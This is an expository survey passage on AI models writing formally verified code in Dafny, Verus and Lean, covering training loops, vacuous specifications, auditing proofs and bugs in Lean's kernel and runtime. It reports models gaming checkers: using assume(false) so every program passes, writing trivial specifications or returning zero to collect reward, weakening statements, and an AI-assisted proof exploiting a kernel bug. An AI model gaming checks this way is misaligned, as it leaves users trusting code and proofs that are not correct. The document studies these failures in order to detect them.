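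Dafny has orders of magnitude fewer GitHub repositories than mainstream languages such as Python, according to *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025). *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) collected Dafny code from the web, but only about 1,200 samples passed its filters. DafnyBench had found about 15,000 files a year earlier, but it also discarded most of them.

The largest training set of F* code described earlier has about 940,000 lines. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has fewer than 2.6 million, based on Anthropic's report that a 13-million-line Lean proof by its model Claude is more than five times as large. Mathlib also consists of mathematics rather than verified programs.

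These figures count different things, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. Verified code is rare because it takes so long to write. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. But agents are now increasing the totals. The F* textbook and TLS projects alone added more than 230,000 lines in 2026, about a quarter of the size of the F* training set.

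### Three explanations for failure

A model could do badly in a rare language because it has seen too little of the syntax, because it does not know the library, or because it cannot work out the proof. Each explanation predicts a different error and a different remedy. The examples use the `Largest` task:

| What the model lacks | Typical error | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Code the checker cannot read | Writing `m = s[0]` in Dafny instead of `m := s[0]` | A short manual or a few examples |
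| Library | References to things that do not exist | Citing an invented Lean lemma called `Array.largest_mem` | A search tool or a list of names |
| Reasoning | Legal code with an incomplete proof | Leaving out the invariant about the elements already visited | A stronger model or a longer search |

In early 2026, AlgoVeri found some support for all three explanations. Gemini-3 Flash mostly made logical errors in Dafny, kept making syntax errors in Verus and invented lemmas in Lean.

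Models needed few examples to learn Dafny's syntax. After Yan and colleagues trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on 3,000 Dafny examples, more than 80% of its programs were valid Dafny. Proofs were much harder. On a test that combined several functions, a model 28 times larger with the same kind of training produced programs that Dafny could verify only 8.3% of the time.

By October 2026, gaps in syntax or library knowledge were not stopping the best models, as Claude Opus 5.5 showed on the longest VeriContest proofs. The remaining failures, such as EasyProver's on the merge sort with eight loops, seem to come more from limits in reasoning.

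### How a checker produces training data

A checker can turn a small amount of training data into a large amount. A model writes many attempts, the checker discards the wrong ones, and the rest are used to train a better model. This filter is more reliable than any available for ordinary code.

Chen and colleagues built such a system for Verus, called SAFE:

1. **Collect programs.** The researchers gathered 45,395 small Rust programs, some translated from Python. GPT-4o rewrote them to use only the parts of Rust that Verus supports, which worked for 21,398.
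2. **Write specifications.** GPT-4o wrote the first set. An open model then learned from the best of these and wrote more, for a total of 19,017.
3. **Write the first proofs.** GPT-4o ran continuously for a month with a long prompt about Verus proofs. Verus accepted its proofs for more than 1,000 functions.
4. **Train.** DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, learned from the accepted proofs. It also learned from failed proofs, each paired with its error messages and a later proof that worked.
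5. **Repeat.** The newly trained model wrote more proofs, Verus checked them, and the accepted ones went into the next round of training. Three rounds produced 9,706 verified programs and 10,486 repair examples.

Step 2 needs a different filter, because Verus cannot check whether a specification describes what people want. Chen and colleagues kept a specification if it accepted at least 80% of a program's correct test results and rejected at least 60% of deliberately wrong ones. For `Largest`, the input [3, 7, 5] has the correct result 7, and a wrong result might be 9. A specification requiring only that no element exceed the result would accept both, and accepting 9 would lower its rejection rate. They chose thresholds that let some incomplete specifications through, since complete ones would have been too hard to prove in the early rounds.

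The researchers tested SAFE on 139 programs with human-written specifications, for which the model had to supply only the proof. DeepSeekCoder's success rate with one attempt was 9.4% before training. Most of the gain came in the first round of training, which raised the rate to 32.4%. It reached 42.4% after the second round and 43.2% after the third.

Weak specifications made the model worse. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the last round of training but replaced its newest proofs with proofs of unfiltered specifications. The model's score fell to 30.2%, from 42.4% a round earlier.

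Training the model to repair failed proofs also helped. It solved 59.7% of the problems with 100 fresh attempts, but 70.5% with ten fresh attempts and ten repairs of each. The small models in the earlier repair experiments often did better by starting again, so training on failed proofs may be what lets a small model use error messages.

### Examples in the prompt

Aggarwal and colleagues improved results in Verus without any training. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, a description of Verus's syntax and five examples, and had it try to translate 562 Dafny programs into Verus. Translations that passed the checks became examples in later prompts. This process produced 247 Verus programs.

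They then tested Llama on 85 functions from a Verus version of HumanEval, where it had to write both the code and the proof. With 256 attempts per function, it solved 11.8% using a basic prompt and 27.1% when the prompt included some of the new examples. A search that repaired the most promising failures raised this to 32.9%. The same examples and search raised GPT-4o's score from 27.1% to 37.7%.

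The examples did not change the models' parameters, so much of the original failure must have come from unfamiliarity with Verus. But most functions remained unsolved, which suggests unfamiliarity was only part of the problem.

The system's output also had to be checked for mistakes. In one check, a model tried to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepted that program, the researchers discarded the specification as too weak. When they ran the process without such checks, the model began using `assume(false)`, which makes any program pass. Translations containing it then became examples for later prompts, and soon all the model's programs used it.

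### More practice from each Dafny program

Bakšys and colleagues applied the same idea to Dafny, starting with 12,800 programming problems that had Python solutions. A language model wrote a specification and test cases for each problem, then an implementation and proof. It could add to the specification at the second stage but not weaken it.

This produced 2,751 verified programs. The researchers turned these programs and the failed attempts into 19,385 exercises. In some, the model had to write a specification from a description. In others, it had to restore missing invariants, and in more than a third, it had to repair a faulty specification or implementation.

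Training on these exercises raised the DafnyBench score of Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 32.4% to 56.9%. Dafny verifies 26.9% of the benchmark's programs without any hints, so the model's contribution rose from 5.5 points to 30.

On a second test, writing a complete Dafny program from a description, the model's pass rate rose from 15.8% to 65.8% with five attempts. Any verified program with a nontrivial specification passed, even if it didn't do everything in the description.

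This method produces mostly easy examples because it keeps only programs that a model can already verify. The system's success rate fell from 47% on problems rated easy to 20% on those rated very hard.

### Rewarding code that the checker accepts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The checker can supply the score, so nobody has to write a correct answer in advance.

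Yan and colleagues used this method to teach models to add specifications to existing Dafny code. They first made 16,300 Dafny programs from Python, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the specifications. When the reward depended only on Dafny accepting the result, the model learned to write trivial specifications, which are easy to verify.

The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. The model earned it only if its precondition allowed every input that the reference allowed and its postcondition implied the reference's postcondition. Dafny can check both requirements automatically.

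On 300 programs that chained several functions together, reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's verification rate from 8.3% to 14.0%. The Claude model used to produce the training data scored 2.7%.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the 2026 thesis mentioned earlier, shows that such gains can be misleading. In its first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But code that merely compiled earned partial credit, and many specifications were weak. One specification required only a non-negative result, so the model returned zero and received full marks.

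The vericoding benchmark has 2,334 Dafny tasks, of which 1,149 remained after filtering out weak and easy ones. After training, a larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters improved from 5.4% to 31.1% on the held-out portion of the remaining tasks, with up to four tries per task. It had mainly learned to write better first answers. In one set of logged tests, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first try.

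Scarcity is especially awkward for this kind of training, because a task teaches the model something only if some of its answers succeed and others fail. Suppose each answer has an independent chance p of success and the model writes K answers. The chance of a mixed result is:

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that four independent answers include both a success and a failure is 87.5% when p is 0.5 but only about 8% when p is 0.02. A large supply of very hard tasks therefore helps little until the model can occasionally solve them.

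### Why skill at mathematics may not carry over

Lean has far more published proofs than Verus, but most are about mathematics. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, argue that what models learn from these proofs transfers poorly to software. Textbooks and online discussions explain how to prove mathematical theorems, but almost nobody has written about how to prove programs correct. Each program also defines its own functions, which Lean's library has no lemmas about, and the tactics that work on them differ from those common in mathematics.

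Their results fit this argument. They tested models on 427 tasks from VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, with the program and specification supplied. The best existing model built for Lean proofs solved about 24% of them with 128 attempts per task.

Li and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically for code. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 Flash wrote its practice material, which included about 281,000 examples of splitting a theorem into lemmas and 151,000 of proving the lemmas. Reinforcement learning then rewarded useful splits. To earn a reward, a split has to pass two checks:

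- Lean must accept a proof that the lemmas together imply the original theorem.
- Random testing must find no case in which a lemma is false.

The reward is higher when the lemmas are simpler than the original theorem, meaning they have fewer logical and program operations. In one example, a function finds the only number in a list that appears once. The theorem about this function has 18 operations. One lemma covers the number that appears once and has seven operations, and another covers the numbers that appear twice and has eight.

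The trained model solved 62.0% of the tasks. The comparison favored it, since it could search for lemmas and revise its proofs, while most of the other models had to write each proof in one attempt. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the search.

The best general models seem to have less trouble moving between mathematics and code. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, proved all 1,325 of Rust-Prover's Lean theorems about Rust programs without special training for that system.

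### Writing more Lean than people had published

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected a complete Lean version to take years, but in September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written one in 11 days.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof of 13 million lines. About 10.5 million remain without the automatically generated boilerplate, still at least four times the size of Mathlib. Dozens of agents, running in parallel on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Lean accepted the proof with only its three standard axioms, and two other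 checking programs confirmed it.

This is strong evidence that a model can write far more code in a language than people have published in it. It also shows that a model can use a library it hasn't memorized. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. The agents wrote most of them during the project, so the model could not have seen those in training.

The agents did need a way to find those theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how theorems depend on each other and lets agents search for theorems using plain-English descriptions. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, says that both people and agents can use it to work on parts of a proof in parallel.

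The project is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the agents followed a published proof. They filled in an enormous number of steps, but mathematicians had already found the main argument. A new program usually has no existing proof to follow, so the model must find the invariants itself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports a similar view from a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. He said the result showed what formalization can now do but revealed nothing about mathematics.

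Lean is also the best documented language of its kind, and the agents used Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, said that people no longer need to write Lean themselves, just as they no longer need to write Python. The Fermat proof supports that claim for Lean, but it is weaker evidence that the same is true of Verus or F*.

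### Languages and features newer than the model

The most direct way to test the effect of scarcity is to give a model a language or feature that did not exist when its training ended. Several projects described earlier did this, though usually for other reasons. Agents coped with F*'s new way of proving that loops finish, with the new language ETAS, and with the experimental Scala that TACIT uses.

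These cases suggest that a capable model can learn a new notation from its prompt, but the new features resembled older ones. F*'s loop proofs work much like Dafny's, and TACIT's programs were mostly ordinary Scala. A completely unfamiliar way of writing proofs could be harder to learn.

Changes between versions can also cause errors. In one of the repair experiments, a small Qwen model wrote obsolete Lean 3. This kind of failure comes from too much old code in the training data rather than too little code overall, so more data would help only if it were up to date.

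A cleaner experiment would change only the language. The comparison of GPT-5 on LeetCode problems in four languages came close, but it involved no proofs and allowed only one attempt. The gap between Java and Haskell might shrink if the model could read the compiler's errors and try again.

### Small open models and frontier models

Specialized training helped small models catch up with the leading general models of 2024, but newer general models have since moved well ahead:

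| Test | Small model before → after training | General model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE's Verus test, one attempt | DeepSeekCoder-33B: 9.4% → 43.2% | GPT-4o: 25.9% with a long prompt |
| DafnyBench, ten attempts | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B: 32.4% → 56.9% | Claude Opus 4.1: 89.2% |
| VERINA, with program and specification supplied | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B: 68.8% after training | Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver: 100%, including disproofs |

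The last row is the least fair comparison, because EasyProver was a later, more elaborate system that could use hundreds of agents on one proof.

The scores don't show whether a large enough model still needs much verified code in its training data, because AI companies rarely disclose what their models trained on. The companies could have used the same loop to generate millions of verified programs. Public verified code would then still be scarce, but the shortage would no longer limit them.

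Scarce training data still affects small open models more, as Qwen 3.6's low score on VeriContest showed. Larger models can help by writing training data for smaller ones, as GPT-4o did for SAFE and GPT-5.2 did for Goedel-Code-Prover. As the larger models improve, they can supply correct proofs for harder programs that earlier versions of the loop had to leave out.

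## What can still be wrong when the checker accepts?

A program that a checker accepts meets its specification, provided the checker works correctly. But the specification may describe the wrong behavior, and the checker or the software beneath it may have a bug. In 2026, researchers found examples of each of these problems in code and proofs that models had written.

### Two useless versions of the largest-element function

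Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the largest-element task to show how a verified program can be worthless. One way is to leave out the postcondition:

```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this method because it has nothing to prove about `m`. It still checks for problems such as endless loops and out-of-bounds access, but this code has no loop and never reads the sequence.

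Another way is to write a postcondition that demands too little:

```dafny
predicate IsLargest(s: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures IsLargest(s, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For the input [5, 3, 7], this method returns 0 instead of 7, but Dafny accepts it because 0 is not negative. A specification so weak that wrong programs satisfy it is called vacuous. This one is easy to overlook because the name `IsLargest` suggests a complete requirement. The postcondition is also wrong for negative numbers. The largest element of [-4, -2] is -2, which the postcondition forbids, so Dafny would reject a correct implementation even though it accepts one that always returns zero.

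An impossible precondition has a similar effect. If the method required `|s| < 0`, no input would qualify, and Dafny would accept the body `m := 0` even with both of the original postconditions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from mathematics. Researchers gave a model the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated the step into Lean but declared `x` a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

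### How often Dafny had nothing to prove

In November 2026, Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this kind of problem occurs. They rebuilt a 2025 system in which a model writes each program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of Python exercises. The researchers then looked for programs with a postcondition that used a predicate or function from a separate specification file:

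| Claude Opus 4.7, November 2026 | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt is a likely cause. Its worked example had no postcondition, only a list of expected results to check when the program runs. Dafny assumes during verification that those results are correct, so its acceptance does not show that the program produces them. The evidence that most of the programs work comes from the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed. For most of the programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they finish without certain run-time errors.

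The 1.9% figure is easy to misread, because a link to a separate specification is neither necessary nor sufficient for a meaningful result. The original `Largest` method in the first section has no such link, but the postconditions written directly in it allow only one answer. The version with `IsLargest` is linked to a separate specification, but that specification is worthless. For HumanEval, it is more worrying that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

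Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component without such a tie. It used Opus 4.7 to write Dafny programs, which a compiler translated into Rust. Of 1,080 fully verified programs for the MBPP-Rust benchmark, 124 (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

Weak specifications could explain many of these failures, but so could Rust translation errors, faulty tests or timeouts. VeriContest provides more direct evidence. Of the 1,316 programs that passed its hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed all of its end-to-end checks, which include tests of the precondition and postcondition. Since all 1,316 had also passed verification, most of the remaining failures probably came from their specifications.

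### Testing a specification with right and wrong answers

Researchers can test a specification by checking that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, as Chen and colleagues did to filter SAFE's training data. The input [5, 3, 7] separates four postconditions for the largest-element task:

| Postcondition | 7 (correct) | 5 | 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
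| The result is in the sequence | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| No element exceeds the result | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| The result is in the sequence and no element exceeds it | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Whether a test finds a faulty postcondition depends on which wrong outputs it tries. A test that tried only 0 would find the fault in the first postcondition but miss the faults in the next two.

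Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, automate this process in Lean. Their system, LeetProof, has a model write a specification and about ten test cases. Before the model writes any code, LeetProof makes three checks on each test case:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The expected output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for that input. LeetProof looks for one by trying random values.

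One task was to decide whether an array is a sorted array that may have been rotated, such as [3, 4, 1, 2]. A draft specification required the array to have this property if the program returned true, but it did not restrict when the program could return false, so a program that always returned false would have satisfied it. The third check found that the specification also allowed false for the input [1, 2, 3], where the correct answer is true. The fix was to change "if" to "if and only if".

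The third check suits tasks with one right answer per input. A function that returns the position of the largest element could correctly return either position for [7, 7], but a specification that allows both would fail the check.

Feng and colleagues also tested the reference specifications of two benchmarks and found defects in 16 of VERINA's 189 and 18 of CLEVER's 161. VERINA's developers addressed 15 of the 16. Some of the defective specifications allowed wrong outputs, and others misstated the requirement. Models' scores for matching the reference specifications are therefore slightly unreliable. Testing probably missed some errors, since Sosso and colleagues later judged 80 of CLEVER's specifications faulty, although they may have used stricter criteria.

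The software that runs these tests can also fail. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) audited old results from four ways of generating VERINA specifications. Of the 469 recorded failures, 357 (76.1%) contained errors from the testing software itself. For one of the four methods, all 165 recorded failures contained such errors. A low score may therefore not measure the quality of the specifications at all.

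### References and human review

Unlike testing, comparing a specification with a trusted reference can cover every input, because a solver or proof assistant can try to prove that the two agree. CLEVER and VERINA both do this. Someone must already have written a correct reference, so the method is more useful for benchmarks than for new software.

*Vero* uses agents to find faults in the references. If an agent concludes that a task is impossible, it can submit a proof instead of a program. Lean can check proofs that no program meets one of the specifications, that the specifications contradict each other, or that the benchmark's own solution fails them. The developers used these proofs to correct their tasks. This method finds specifications that are too strict but not those that are too weak, because a program can easily satisfy a weak specification.

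For new software, a person usually has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want. Test cases can make this easier by showing which outputs the specification allows, so the reader doesn't have to understand all of its logic. Review by a language model is a weaker substitute. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of model-written Verus specifications in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Human review is also imperfect, as the errors in CLEVER's handwritten specifications show.

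### Models that write their own specifications

When a model writes both the specification and the program, an omission in the specification can hide the same omission in the code. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* with 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model received a description and a function signature, then wrote a specification followed by a program. A verifier for that language checked the program against the specification.

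The researchers wrote a list of requirements for each problem, which the model did not see. A solver checked whether the model's specification covered every requirement. As in VERINA, a precondition that excluded valid inputs did not count as correct.

Across four models, the verifier accepted 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% of attempts also had a specification that covered the full requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at about 60%. Its results varied widely by language:

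| Claude Sonnet 5, out of 100 problems, no repairs | C | Java | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted the program | 73 | 90 | 96 | 79 |
| Accepted, and the specification was complete | 30 | 65 | 68 | 76 |
| Accepted when the researchers supplied the specification | 87 | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Verus, the verifier used for Rust, accepted Sonnet 5's programs for almost all of the benchmark, but more than a quarter of the accepted programs had incomplete specifications. C was harder, probably because a C specification must also state which pointers are valid and which memory the function may change.

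A repair loop does not fix an incomplete specification, because the model revises only the program. For DeepSeek V3.2's C programs, repairs raised the number accepted from 34 to 60, but the number accepted with complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11.

Qian and colleagues then asked the models to list the individual requirements before writing the specification, and to review the result for omissions. Average coverage of the requirements rose from 71.6% to 77.6%. But the verifier accepted fewer programs, because fuller specifications can be harder to prove. In Rust, Kimi K2.7 Code went from 91 accepted programs to 60. Average complete success rose only slightly, from 44.1% to 45.6%, and reached 49.1% when the models could also repair their programs. Sonnet 5 reached 65.5%.

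These scores may somewhat understate the models' ability, because specifications that the scoring software could not interpret received no credit. But other tests also show that specifications are a weak point. GPT-5.5 wrote correct ones for 48.31% of the original VeriContest problems. LeetProof did much better on VERINA, where Feng and colleagues judged 97.4% of its specifications correct. VERINA's tasks are relatively simple, but the result suggests that a model can fix many omissions if a test shows it a wrong output that its specification allows.

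### When the proof is about a different program

A correct specification does not help if the proof is about something other than the code that will run. In the Dafny examples, the compiler and the verifier read the same file. But some developers ask a model to rewrite an existing program in a language such as Lean and then prove theorems about the new version. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, the model may leave out an error case or assume that two events never overlap, and the checker will still accept the proof.

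One example comes from a benchmark called SysMoBench. Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models, descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real programs.

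A translator with fixed rules, such as Aeneas, which Rust-Prover uses, is easier to trust because fixing one of its rules corrects every program it affects. Comparing the outputs of the original and translated programs, as Hassnain did with Rust translations, can reveal further errors.

### Auditing a Lean proof

Models sometimes exploit loopholes, for instance by weakening a statement or adding an axiom, so an audit should not assume that the author was honest. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena Project blog, set out four questions for such an audit in November 2026, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which applied them to 26 proofs on its own site, summarizes them as follows:

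1. Does the formal statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which lets a, b and c be any natural numbers instead of only positive ones. The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition because a false statement can still be well formed, but nobody could prove it in a sound system. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed.

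If an agent received a fixed theorem to prove, the auditor must also confirm that the agent did not change the statement. Rust-Prover makes this check. If the agent chose the statement itself, a person has to compare it with the claim it is meant to express. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the papers came with Lean proofs could easily have assumed so.

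The auditor also has to read the definitions that the statement uses. A theorem that `Largest` satisfies `IsLargest` doesn't show that `Largest` is correct if `IsLargest` only means "not negative". Some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard estimates that a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the statement, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. He considers the proof's success the best evidence that the statement is right, because an error in the list of groups would probably have made the statement unprovable.

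Compiling the code confirms that the files contain the proof, but very large projects can be difficult to compile. Buzzard could not compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had first put the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can run commands while it compiles, including ones that delete files.

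The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so an auditor can check that the theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The list can also change harmlessly. When Artificial Wasteland used a newer release of Lean, eight of its theorems listed an additional standard axiom, although their meaning had not changed.

A proof can be sound even when its description is wrong. For example, in a small audit by the publisher of the site Artificial Wasteland, all 26 of the site's files passed in six different kernels, but 13 of its descriptions claimed more than the files proved.

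### The 2026 bug in Lean's kernel

Even a proof of the right statement depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish its statement. In Lean, the most important part of that base is the kernel, and in July 2026 an AI-assisted proof exploited a bug in it.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, but it was invalid. The conjecture predicts that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, will always lead to 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean and leads its development, explains what went wrong.

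The bug affected how the kernel checked definitions that nested one data type inside another. The kernel built a simplified version of each such definition. If the type's contents didn't use a parameter, the simplified version left that parameter out before the kernel had checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression in the parameter and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

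Normal Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks a definition before passing it to the kernel. The Collatz proof bypassed this check by using code that sent its definition directly to the kernel. Someone writing a proof in good faith was therefore very unlikely to exploit the bug by accident. This is less reassuring for proofs by AI agents, which may try many unusual approaches to get a proof accepted.

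An independent kernel should catch this kind of error, but the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean kernel written in Rust. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited that one too. Nanoda's developers had already fixed it, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

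On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the exploit had worked even with comparator, the tool they recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Patrick Hulin found another, less serious kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator (Lean, 2026).

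### Whether more kernels solve the problem

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts the value of independent checkers. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares using them to towing a spare car that breaks down when the first one does.

New evidence weakened this argument within days. De Moura reported on August 1 that an OpenAI researcher had used a model specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came up in deliberate tests, not in proofs that people were relying on, but they show that a second kernel can help. The Collatz case shows that a second kernel must be up to date, and that two kernels do not guarantee safety against an author who can find a bug in each.

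Lean has since added a command, released in October, that can recheck a project with four additional kernels (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, provided the set theory the proof relies on is consistent. This assurance is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

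Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the compiler or the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. Lean's developers therefore wrote a Rust version and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. A user can run both versions, and the same compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to affect both.

Lean's display can also be wrong when its kernel is right. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in a runtime function that extracts part of a string. Security researchers found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and exploited it to make Lean 4.33.1 display a very short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Ilunga stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault.

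### A buffer overflow beneath a verified program

Runtime bugs can affect verified programs as well as proofs. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. That theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but the project also includes proofs about the compression format.

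In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes testing lean-zip in 2026. He removed the theorems and documentation to hide the fact that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent test it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

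One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which the agents who built the program had not verified. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used this number without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would crash when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra space for its own records. It did this calculation with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claimed the largest possible size, the calculation became:

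(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. This is a buffer overflow, one of the memory errors Lean is supposed to prevent. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of a read could be vulnerable.

The proofs missed this bug because they assumed the runtime worked. The lack of memory errors in the verified code is encouraging, but it is partly due to Lean's type system, which prevents many such errors without a separate proof.

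One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove theorems about the compiled program instead of its source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) reports a machine-checked proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on ordinary 64-bit PC processors. The proof covers all of the program's machine code, including the standard C library, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It still relies on a formal model of the processor and Linux, and an error in that model could make the conclusion wrong.

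## Does success on single functions carry over to real software?

Agents can now prove properties of real software, but mostly for existing code and for requirements that are simple or worked out by people. The largest project of 2026 covered 123 libraries, and its main result was that they do not crash. In 2025, models still did badly on programs with several functions that depended on each other.

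### Why size adds a new difficulty

Dafny and Verus check each function separately. When one function calls another, the verifier relies on the called function's specification and ignores its body. This keeps each proof small, but each function's specification has to be strong enough to verify its callers.

Suppose a second method uses `Largest` to work out how far a list of numbers stays below a limit:

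```dafny
method Headroom(s: seq<int>, limit: int) returns (room: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= limit
  ensures room >= 0
{
  var m := Largest(s);
  room := limit - m;
}
```

Dafny has to prove that `m` is at most `limit`. It can, because the precondition requires that no element exceed `limit`, and the postcondition of `Largest` guarantees that `m` is one of the elements. If that postcondition guaranteed only that no element exceeds `m`, Dafny would still accept `Largest` but reject `Headroom`. Both method bodies would be correct, and the error would appear in `Headroom` even though the postcondition of `Largest` needed fixing.

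A benchmark that supplies the specification of a single function avoids this problem. In a larger program, the author has to guess what the callers will need, and a stronger guarantee is harder to prove. Errors also compound. If a model got each function right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten functions right in a ten-function program 35% of the time, and all hundred right in a hundred-function program 0.003% of the time. A repair loop improves those odds only if the model can tell which function to change.

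Later edits can also break proofs elsewhere in the program. If a developer removes the guarantee that `m` is in the sequence, `Largest` still verifies, but an error appears in every caller that needed the guarantee. Changing a definition that many specifications share can break all of their proofs.

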